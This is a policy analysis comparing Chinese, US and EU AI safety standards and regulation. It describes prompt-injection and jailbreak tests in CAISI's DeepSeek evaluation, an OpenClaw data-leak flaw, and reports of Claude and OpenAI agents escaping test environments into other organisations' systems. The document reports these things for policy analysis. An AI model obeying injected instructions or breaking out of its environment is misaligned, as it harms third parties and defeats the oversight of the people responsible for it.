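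TC260-003 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or replicate or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The warning came with no test, and GB/T 45654 omits it. This looks like dilution by the definition used for other standards, because the earlier text was stronger. But the practical loss was small, and TC260 had meanwhile covered the same dangers at greater length in its Framework. There is no sign that competition with the United States influenced the change.

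Pressure from Chinese industry had clearer effects. TC260-003 let companies build services on another developer's model only if that model was registered in China. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reports that the draft national standard dropped this rule after companies and experts questioned it, which left Chinese firms free to build on American open models such as Llama 3. At the time, the US Congress was considering restrictions on Chinese use of those models. The draft also loosened a rule that companies suspend users who enter harmful requests three times in a row or five times in a day, by letting companies set the limit themselves.

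GB/T 45654 also dropped a requirement more obviously connected with rivalry. Under TC260-003, companies had to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power was stable, a natural worry for a country under American export controls. The remaining requirements mostly test content, and China would probably want such a test even without a foreign competitor, because the Communist Party wants control over public information.

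CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Standardization Administration of China's text and finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies. Several of these companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped to draft the standard.

### Working Group 9

TC260's AI safety work used to belong mainly to a group that also handled subjects such as quantum computing. Working Group 9, which TC260 announced on 20 March 2026, deals only with AI. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to Concordia AI, the vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state security-testing centre.

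The group had 89 member organisations when it first met on 31 March. According to SESEC, they included the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. So rivalry has not kept American companies out of the group that drafts China's AI safety standards. But membership is only weak evidence of influence, and SESEC doesn't attribute any change in a draft to a foreign member.

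At the first meeting, Zhou called on members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Four days later, TC260 published more ordinary priorities: the grading of applications, companies' security capabilities, human-like AI services, agents, safety guardrails, and data protection. Concordia AI will judge the group partly by whether it updates TC260's January 2025 plan of future standards.

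By its second plenary, on 12 and 13 May, the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards. Over 350 representatives from more than 200 organisations attended, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

State testing bodies have been slow to measure frontier risks too. CAICT's expanded safety benchmark includes these risks, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the benchmark's subjects. Its first results of the year covered agents on phones and other devices, and many of these agents failed to refuse malicious tasks reliably. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led effort directed at familiar problems such as data leaks and made-up answers.

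### The mandatory standard on agents

Working Group 9 is preparing two mandatory standards. One covers AI services that imitate human companionship. SESEC heard members argue over how to prevent emotional over-reliance, protect children and let users delete what a service remembers about them. Some also thought the draft's two levels of requirements were too coarse. The group's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027, after the draft is rewritten to match regulations the government issued in April 2026.

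The other goes further towards frontier safety. It would apply to AI agents that run on a device or in the cloud and use other software to carry out a user's request. The draft that SESEC saw presented requires human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs, continuous monitoring, and ways to block abnormal behaviour and shut an agent down in an emergency. If the final text keeps these provisions, control over agents will be a legal duty in China, whereas ISO/IEC TS 8200, the Chinese-led specification on controllability, is voluntary.

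Participants at the spring meeting objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules might hold back innovation if they came too early. The first objection is a serious problem for a mandatory standard, because a company has to know whether the law covers its product. An ordinary assistant that can add an appointment to a calendar already uses another program to meet a request.

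The Standardization Administration of China's notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), approved the project on 27 June and gave the drafters 18 months, so the deadline is the end of 2027. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, leads the work with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the computer emergency response centre.

Chinese coverage presented the standard partly in terms of international competition. 宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, a newspaper article that Xinhua republished, calls it the world's first mandatory standard on agent safety and says it will provide a legal basis for market access and testing. The article describes growing competition over technology and standards, and presents the project as a way for China to gain influence over international rules on agents. The competitive motive is explicit here, but it comes from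 a journalist praising the project rather than from the drafters.

A domestic scare explains the timing better. OpenClaw, an agent program, spread quickly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about flaws in it on 5 February, and in March the emergency response centre described how hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. Concordia AI noted that China was already drafting standards on agents, but expected the episode to speed them up. The official timetable shows no great hurry. The standard on agents has the longest schedule of the 29 mandatory standards in the notice, which cover products from heated tobacco to electric wheelchairs.

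TC260 moved faster on a voluntary guide to how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) records a consultation of only two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), the mandatory standard would extend Chinese AI rules from content and training data to systems that act on their own.

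China Mobile also supports two projects at the International Telecommunication Union: *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, due in 2027, and *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent*, due in early 2028. Four China Mobile engineers submitted a draft with 55 measures, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing. If these texts are adopted, China's domestic rules and the international ones may resemble each other because the same company helped to write both.

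### Grading applications and handling emergencies

On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft standard for grading AI applications. It develops the Framework's five-level scale. Under the draft, a company describes where its application is used, what task it does, and how capable and autonomous it is. The company then judges how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The possible harms fall into five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking and wider social effects, and ethics.

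An application's overall grade is the highest grade it receives for any one type of risk. If a hospital system posed a low risk to information but a major risk to patients, its overall grade would be major. This avoids the weakness of the averages in GB/T 45654, where good answers on one subject can make up for dangerous ones on another. But the draft only sorts applications into levels and doesn't yet attach duties to each level. TC260 has asked for help in drafting separate documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting, which could set those duties.

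China Briefing gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027 and says the long consultation suggests that TC260 expects many comments. The year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication.

TC260's guide to AI emergencies, published in September 2025, covers harmful content, data incidents such as leaks, and cyberattacks on AI systems. It ranks incidents on four levels, with a mass leak of sensitive personal data on the second-highest and AI misinformation that threatens national security on the highest. Companies should prepare response teams and run drills. They must also notify regulators of significant incidents, which the draft ISO/IEC 25870 does not require.

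Concordia AI found only brief references to frontier risks in the guide, such as a model that shares hacking techniques, and nothing on loss of control. An agent that resisted shutdown would fit none of the three types unless it also caused a leak or an attack. The reporting channels could still be useful then. The guide follows China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents and President Xi's April 2025 call for emergency planning on AI, so its origins appear to be domestic.

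### Leaving international standards or adapting them

Some Chinese officials do talk about self-sufficiency. Yang Lei of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told a meeting in December 2025 that China had relied on foreign chips, models and testing methods but was moving to a "closed-loop" system. According to SESEC, this means developing everything in China, including the tests. GB/T 45654 fits that description, since its reference list contains only Chinese standards and rules.

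GB/T 46347, the October 2025 standard on managing AI risk, is a better test of the claim because an international standard on the same subject already existed. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) lists three sources for it: ISO/IEC 23894, the TC260 Framework and China's identical copy of ISO 31000, the general risk standard. An assessor scores an organisation on six abilities (planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review) and places it on a scale from "Initial" to "Optimization".

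GB/T 46347 doesn't legally count as an adoption of ISO/IEC 23894, even a modified one, so a company can't simply present its existing work under ISO/IEC 23894 as compliance with the Chinese standard. But the standards are not fragmented, because much of that work would be reusable. The European committee JTC 21 also builds on ISO/IEC 23894, and SESEC expects companies that have prepared for the EU's AI Act to find a large overlap in how they identify, analyse and monitor risks.

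The overlap could matter even though GB/T 46347 is voluntary. The China Electronics Standardization Institute has announced trial assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries, and SESEC thinks Chinese customers may soon expect suppliers to have been assessed. But the standard does little for frontier safety. The main risks SESEC lists from it are discrimination, biased data, privacy violations, deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like.

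Chinese companies have a commercial reason to stay close to international standards. At a meeting in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei, Alibaba and other companies discussed the trouble Chinese AI firms have abroad because their practices don't match international standards. The participants concluded that standards had become critical for entering foreign markets and getting other countries to accept Chinese technology.

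China is therefore adapting international standards for management processes and writing its own for content. Zhou's idea of recognising foreign test results is likewise harder to apply to content. Two countries could plausibly accept each other's results on whether an attacker can hijack an agent, but a foreign laboratory is unlikely to certify that a chatbot respects core socialist values.

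## The United States moves from safety to security

English, unlike Chinese, has separate words for safety and security. In 2025 the American government dropped "safety" from the name of its main AI testing office, now called CAISI, and built its new duties around security. CAISI also helps industry write voluntary standards, so its view of what counts as a danger can influence what Americans propose in SC 42.

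### The AI Safety Institute

In October 2023 President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He warned in its opening lines that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and threaten national security. The order also required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. It singled out models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

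Within days the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2024 the institute adopted the goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practices and supporting other organisations working on them. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release, though it had no power to stop a release. NIST published the institute's draft guidance on how developers should evaluate and mitigate risks, and in November the institute convened its foreign counterparts in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

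President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, but the institute stayed open.

### Paris and London

Three weeks later Vice President J. D. Vance told the AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke instead about AI's opportunities. He criticised foreign governments for tightening their rules on American technology companies, and warned the audience against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

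Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same week. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. But its researchers kept studying whether people can keep control of advanced AI. In July 2025 the institute launched a fund for research on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend.

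### The new list of duties

The American change came on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", then said in the next sentence that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, called the language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick also exaggerated what the old institute could do, since its guidance had been voluntary.

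The statement gives CAISI six duties, which differ from the earlier mandate as follows:

| Subject | Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber tests | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | Kept, with cyber, biological and chemical risks named |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Kept, still voluntary |
| Guidance for developers | Safety practices in general | Narrowed to the security of AI systems |
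| Loss of control | Models that evade human control | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination and disinformation | Among the harms in Biden's order | Not mentioned |
| Rivals' models | Not a stated duty | Added: their capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Foreign regulation | Joint work with other countries' institutes | Added: guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
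| International standards | Cooperation on consensus standards | Added: "ensure U.S. dominance" |

The remaining tests cover much of what frontier-safety researchers worry about. CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that could exclude dangers nobody has yet observed. But the three risks listed after it are only examples, so the wording doesn't rule out tests for loss of control.

Under the statement, CAISI is to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, but it has no matching duty for American systems, although a model that hides its actions from its developers is a problem in any country. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

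The duty on international standards calls for American leadership but doesn't specify what the standards should contain. An American delegation could dominate SC 42 with a strict text on biological risk or with one that requires almost nothing. The duty to resist foreign regulation gives the delegation a reason to prefer the weaker text, because other governments can make a voluntary standard legally binding. No public record from SC 42 shows that American delegates have pushed for weaker text for this reason.

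### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan, Trump's main statement of AI policy. One of its recommendations was to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan said that some of these bodies' AI initiatives promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards on facial recognition and surveillance. It called for the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to support innovation, promote American values and resist authoritarian influence.

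The plan confirmed CAISI's role in testing frontier models for national security risks and directed it to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. The plan recommended research on interpretability and on ways to control AI systems, with CAISI as a partner. The administration therefore still treated control as a research problem, although the Commerce statement left it out of CAISI's testing duties.

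The international network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and continued to publish advice on testing models. In May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups that it had formed to support the AI Safety Institute. Neither change is by itself evidence that any safety project ended.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

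CAISI carried out its new duty towards rivals in September 2025 by publishing an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks in fields from software engineering to cybersecurity, as GovConExec reported. In some areas, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

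Two of the tests concerned security. In the first, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might encounter a message with a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger, which a safe agent would ignore. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions, and in simulations its agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. The second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

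CAISI also measured political content, price and popularity. DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the security flaws and the censorship together as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security.

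The hijacking and jailbreak results are useful to anyone choosing a model, and the gaps are too large to dismiss as noise. The choice of comparison is weaker, because DeepSeek releases its weights while three of the four American models are closed, which lets their developers add safeguards that users can't remove. Only gpt-oss is also open, and headline figures that pool the American models don't show how it did alone. In early 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American network company, had tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and all of them worked, but 96% also worked on Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model. Part of the difference may therefore come from whether a model is open or how careful its developer is.

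CAISI, which compared the two countries' models, also has an interest in the result because it must promote American dominance in standards. GovConExec quotes Lutnick's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* links the evaluation to the Action Plan's aim of securing American leadership. The evaluation also included price and download figures, which belong in a market comparison, and mixing them with security tests makes it look more like advocacy than it needed to.

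The political test puts American and Chinese requirements in direct conflict. TC260's tests penalise answers that Beijing sees as harming China's national interest or image, while CAISI treats repeating Beijing's account of events as a fault. The same answer about Taiwan could pass in China and fail in the United States. Rivalry does explain this small piece of fragmentation, although CAISI's evaluation is not binding and the subject has little to do with frontier risk.

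### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. Two months later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order went beyond the hands-off approach of 2025 by giving the government a formal way to see powerful models early.

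The order creates a category of "covered frontier models". Officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold. A developer may then give the government access to its model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models* notes that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The shorter period weakens the provision, but there is no evidence of who asked for it. American developers' commercial interests or fear of losing time to China could explain the change.

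Of Biden's three dangers, the new category keeps only the cyber one. A model that could help to design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and NIST's director appears only as the channel through which the departments in charge consult the Commerce Secretary. This leaves the most important judgement about frontier models to an intelligence agency.

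That arrangement makes sense for the tests themselves, since a public list of successful attacks would help attackers. But it is a poor basis for an international standard, because SC 42 can't adopt a threshold that its members aren't allowed to read, and a foreign developer can't check its model against one.

### An office without a head

CAISI meanwhile grew weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). NIST's director has been running both CAISI and NIST, and other staff have left.

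The office also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the office more money and attention. Meanwhile, standards committees cannot use findings that the office does not publish.

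Some work has continued in public. In October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the office's newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI and has required federal agencies to use it since September.

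In June the House science committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill becomes law, a president would find it harder to close CAISI but could still ignore it.

### The autumn accord

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Because no human attacker was behind these security breaches, they were also loss-of-control incidents.

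On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
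2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's first layer is broader than CAISI's list of duties because it includes alignment and unintended behaviour, which the Commerce statement left out. The third layer includes outside evaluation, which SC 42's standards only touch on. But the accord sets no thresholds and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether the companies comply.

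The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and left open the possibility of later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. Trump was planning a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

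The American position has moved less abroad. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi Jinping asked for coordination between the two countries and for AI to remain under human control. By the next day, Trump was saying that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules (News Made Clear, *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if he would accept a bargain with China but no rules from an international body. His opposition to global regulation does not extend to voluntary ISO/IEC standards.

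### Did security language save the tests?

Some observers welcomed the renaming in 2025. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the office's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. On this view, calling the work "security" protected the tests from politicians who associated "safety" with censorship and regulation. Later events partly support this view. CAISI kept biological, chemical and cyber testing among its duties and ran a joint exercise with Britain's institute, and a Republican wrote the bill to make the office permanent. Nobody can know whether the office would have lasted as long if it were still called the AI Safety Institute.

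A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competitiveness. The office's list of duties supports his argument on loss of control. When models began breaking out of test environments, the office had relevant cyber expertise but no stated duty to look for that behaviour in American models. The White House then asked the companies to look for it themselves.

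MacKenzie was more accurate about misuse, and Carvao was more accurate about accidents and loss of control. The gap in the mandate has mattered less since September 2026, because a document that the president signed includes alignment again. CAISI's lack of a director, small budget and unpublished reports now limit it more than the wording of its duties does, because they affect weapons tests as much as other tests.

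### China and domestic politics

Domestic politics mainly explains what the administration removed. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party complained of "Radical Leftwing ideas" and promised to repeal Biden's order, months before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington. Lutnick attacked censorship and regulation in his statement, and the references that the Action Plan directed NIST to delete are familiar targets in American party politics.

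Rivalry with China better explains what the administration added. Two of CAISI's six duties concern adversaries' AI systems, and the Action Plan names China in its section on international bodies. The duty to oppose foreign regulation probably has more to do with Europe, where American developers sell their models and are subject to the AI Act.

Trump combined two arguments when he refused to put "brakes" on AI in September 2026. He compared fears about AI to the "hoaxes" of climate change and the Russia investigation, and he said that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). He also cited that lead as his reason for not cooperating with China on the technology, though Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments were discussing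 the subject in private. Competition with China is thus an argument against stricter rules at home even where it isn't the original reason for opposing them.

Britain's experience also suggests that rivalry didn't require cutting so much safety content. Britain faced the same Chinese competitors, and its institute adopted the word "security" and stopped working on bias, but it kept its research on loss of control. The comparison is imperfect because Britain isn't trying to lead the AI race. The American mandate is weaker on loss of control than Biden's order was, so safety content was diluted in national policy. No comparable cut is known in an ISO/IEC text, and Trump's repeal of the order can be explained by his party's 2024 promise, without reference to China.

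## The EU's systemic-risk requirements and the standards behind them

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, which CAISI's list of duties leaves out. The Act also sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and relies on CEN and CENELEC to supply harmonised standards for those systems. The EU has kept the legal dates for the most capable models but postponed the high-risk rules.

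### Articles 51 and 55

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

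A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Developers can make this estimate before training starts. They should notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, according to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

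The threshold measures the computing power used in training, which is only a rough guide to danger, and more models will pass it as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add other criteria.

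*Article 55* gives the providers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the equipment it runs on from cyberattack.

The article doesn't explain what a good evaluation looks like or how much risk is too much. Providers may rely on a code of practice for guidance until a harmonised standard is published. Following the standard would give them a presumption of conformity, whereas following the code doesn't conclusively prove that they have obeyed the law.

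### Inside the Safety and Security chapter

The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models have systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that a signatory must always assess:

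- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter offers examples from major accidents to discrimination.

A developer preparing a model that knows a lot of biology would first write a framework with measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. The lowest tier might cover models that can explain published research, and the next might cover models that can guide an amateur through difficult laboratory work. The framework must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, the safeguards each tier requires, and an estimate of when a future model will reach the next tier.

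The developer then tests the model. Its testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, and must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days enough time for most evaluations. The developer uses the results to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, though the estimate can be as simple as "moderate".

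The developer compares the result with its own criteria and allows a safety margin for errors. It may continue only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, and restrict or withhold the model if necessary, before assessing the risk again.

It must also protect the model's weights. At a minimum, the chapter requires protection against an attacker equivalent to about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The protection must also cover insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy its own weights. The minimum does not name foreign intelligence services, which great-power rivalry makes the most likely thieves, but developers must plan for any other attackers they expect.

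The developer should give the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the developer justifies releasing the model and provides all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation. The developer also describes the safeguards and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim one. It normally has to update the reports for its most capable models every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

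Independent outside experts must also evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

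| What the model contributed to | Days to report after learning of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them itself | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

The chapter therefore includes requirements for all six of the frontier-safety practices that SC 42's main standards omit or only touch on. Signatories may rely on international standards that cover these practices, but few exist so far.

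### Who signed

The EU code of practice had 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect (Kroet, 2025). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had signed, and Meta had declined (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

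By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In April the list had included 28 companies. Eight had since left the list, none of them a leading developer, and one had joined.

No Chinese developer appears on either list. This may reflect political distance, but companies can have other reasons. Meta, which is also absent, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Chinese developers are therefore not in the group of signatories that meets under the AI Office to discuss how to apply the Code.

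### Is the Code too weak?

In March 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, criticised a draft of the Code for narrowing the law. It argued that once a model counts as having systemic risk, its provider must deal with any systemic risk to health, safety, security, rights or society, and shouldn't get to decide again whether each risk is significant enough.

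The chairs emphasise another part of the legal definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Biased career advice might not qualify under this reading, even if a popular model gave it to millions of people, because weaker models give it too. Under the final Code, developers must consider discrimination when they list possible risks but can drop it after analysis. The four named risks remain under either reading.

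A second criticism is that the industry had too much influence. The chairs were independent experts, but developers commented on several rounds of drafts, as did civil society groups and other specialists. The chairs acknowledge "difficult trade-offs". Developers also keep a lot of discretion. They choose their own risk tiers, which a company could set so high that its models never reach them, and they judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable.

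Defenders reply that the fair comparison is with what companies were doing before. CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes well beyond current industry practice. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, expected it to push frontier companies towards safer practices. The chairs, who wrote it themselves, call it the best framework of its kind in the world.

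The Code's defenders have the better case on process. The Code requires a company to justify its threshold to a regulator that can investigate and fine it, while a purely voluntary framework lets the company set a lenient threshold without explaining it to anyone. The critics are right that the AI Office will need the expertise to challenge a weak justification. In July 2025 the chairs recommended expanding the office's safety unit to 100 people and paying technical staff much more.

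### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order recalls, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The first test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In October the AI Office asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the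 Commission had only sent its questions and was assessing the answers.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers dispute whether the Act covers both companies' incidents, which happened during testing, because the Act exempts research. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment. The answer may depend on whether the models were already on the market. If the exemption covers the tests, the EU's rules would miss some of the clearest examples of loss of control so far.

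### JTC 21 and the high-risk rules

The makers of high-risk systems can't use the Code. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is to write the harmonised standards for those systems. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, traceability, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

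None of the ten areas covers general-purpose models. Article 55 anticipates a harmonised standard for them, but there is no known public request for one. The Code, a stopgap under the law, therefore remains the EU's main text on frontier risk.

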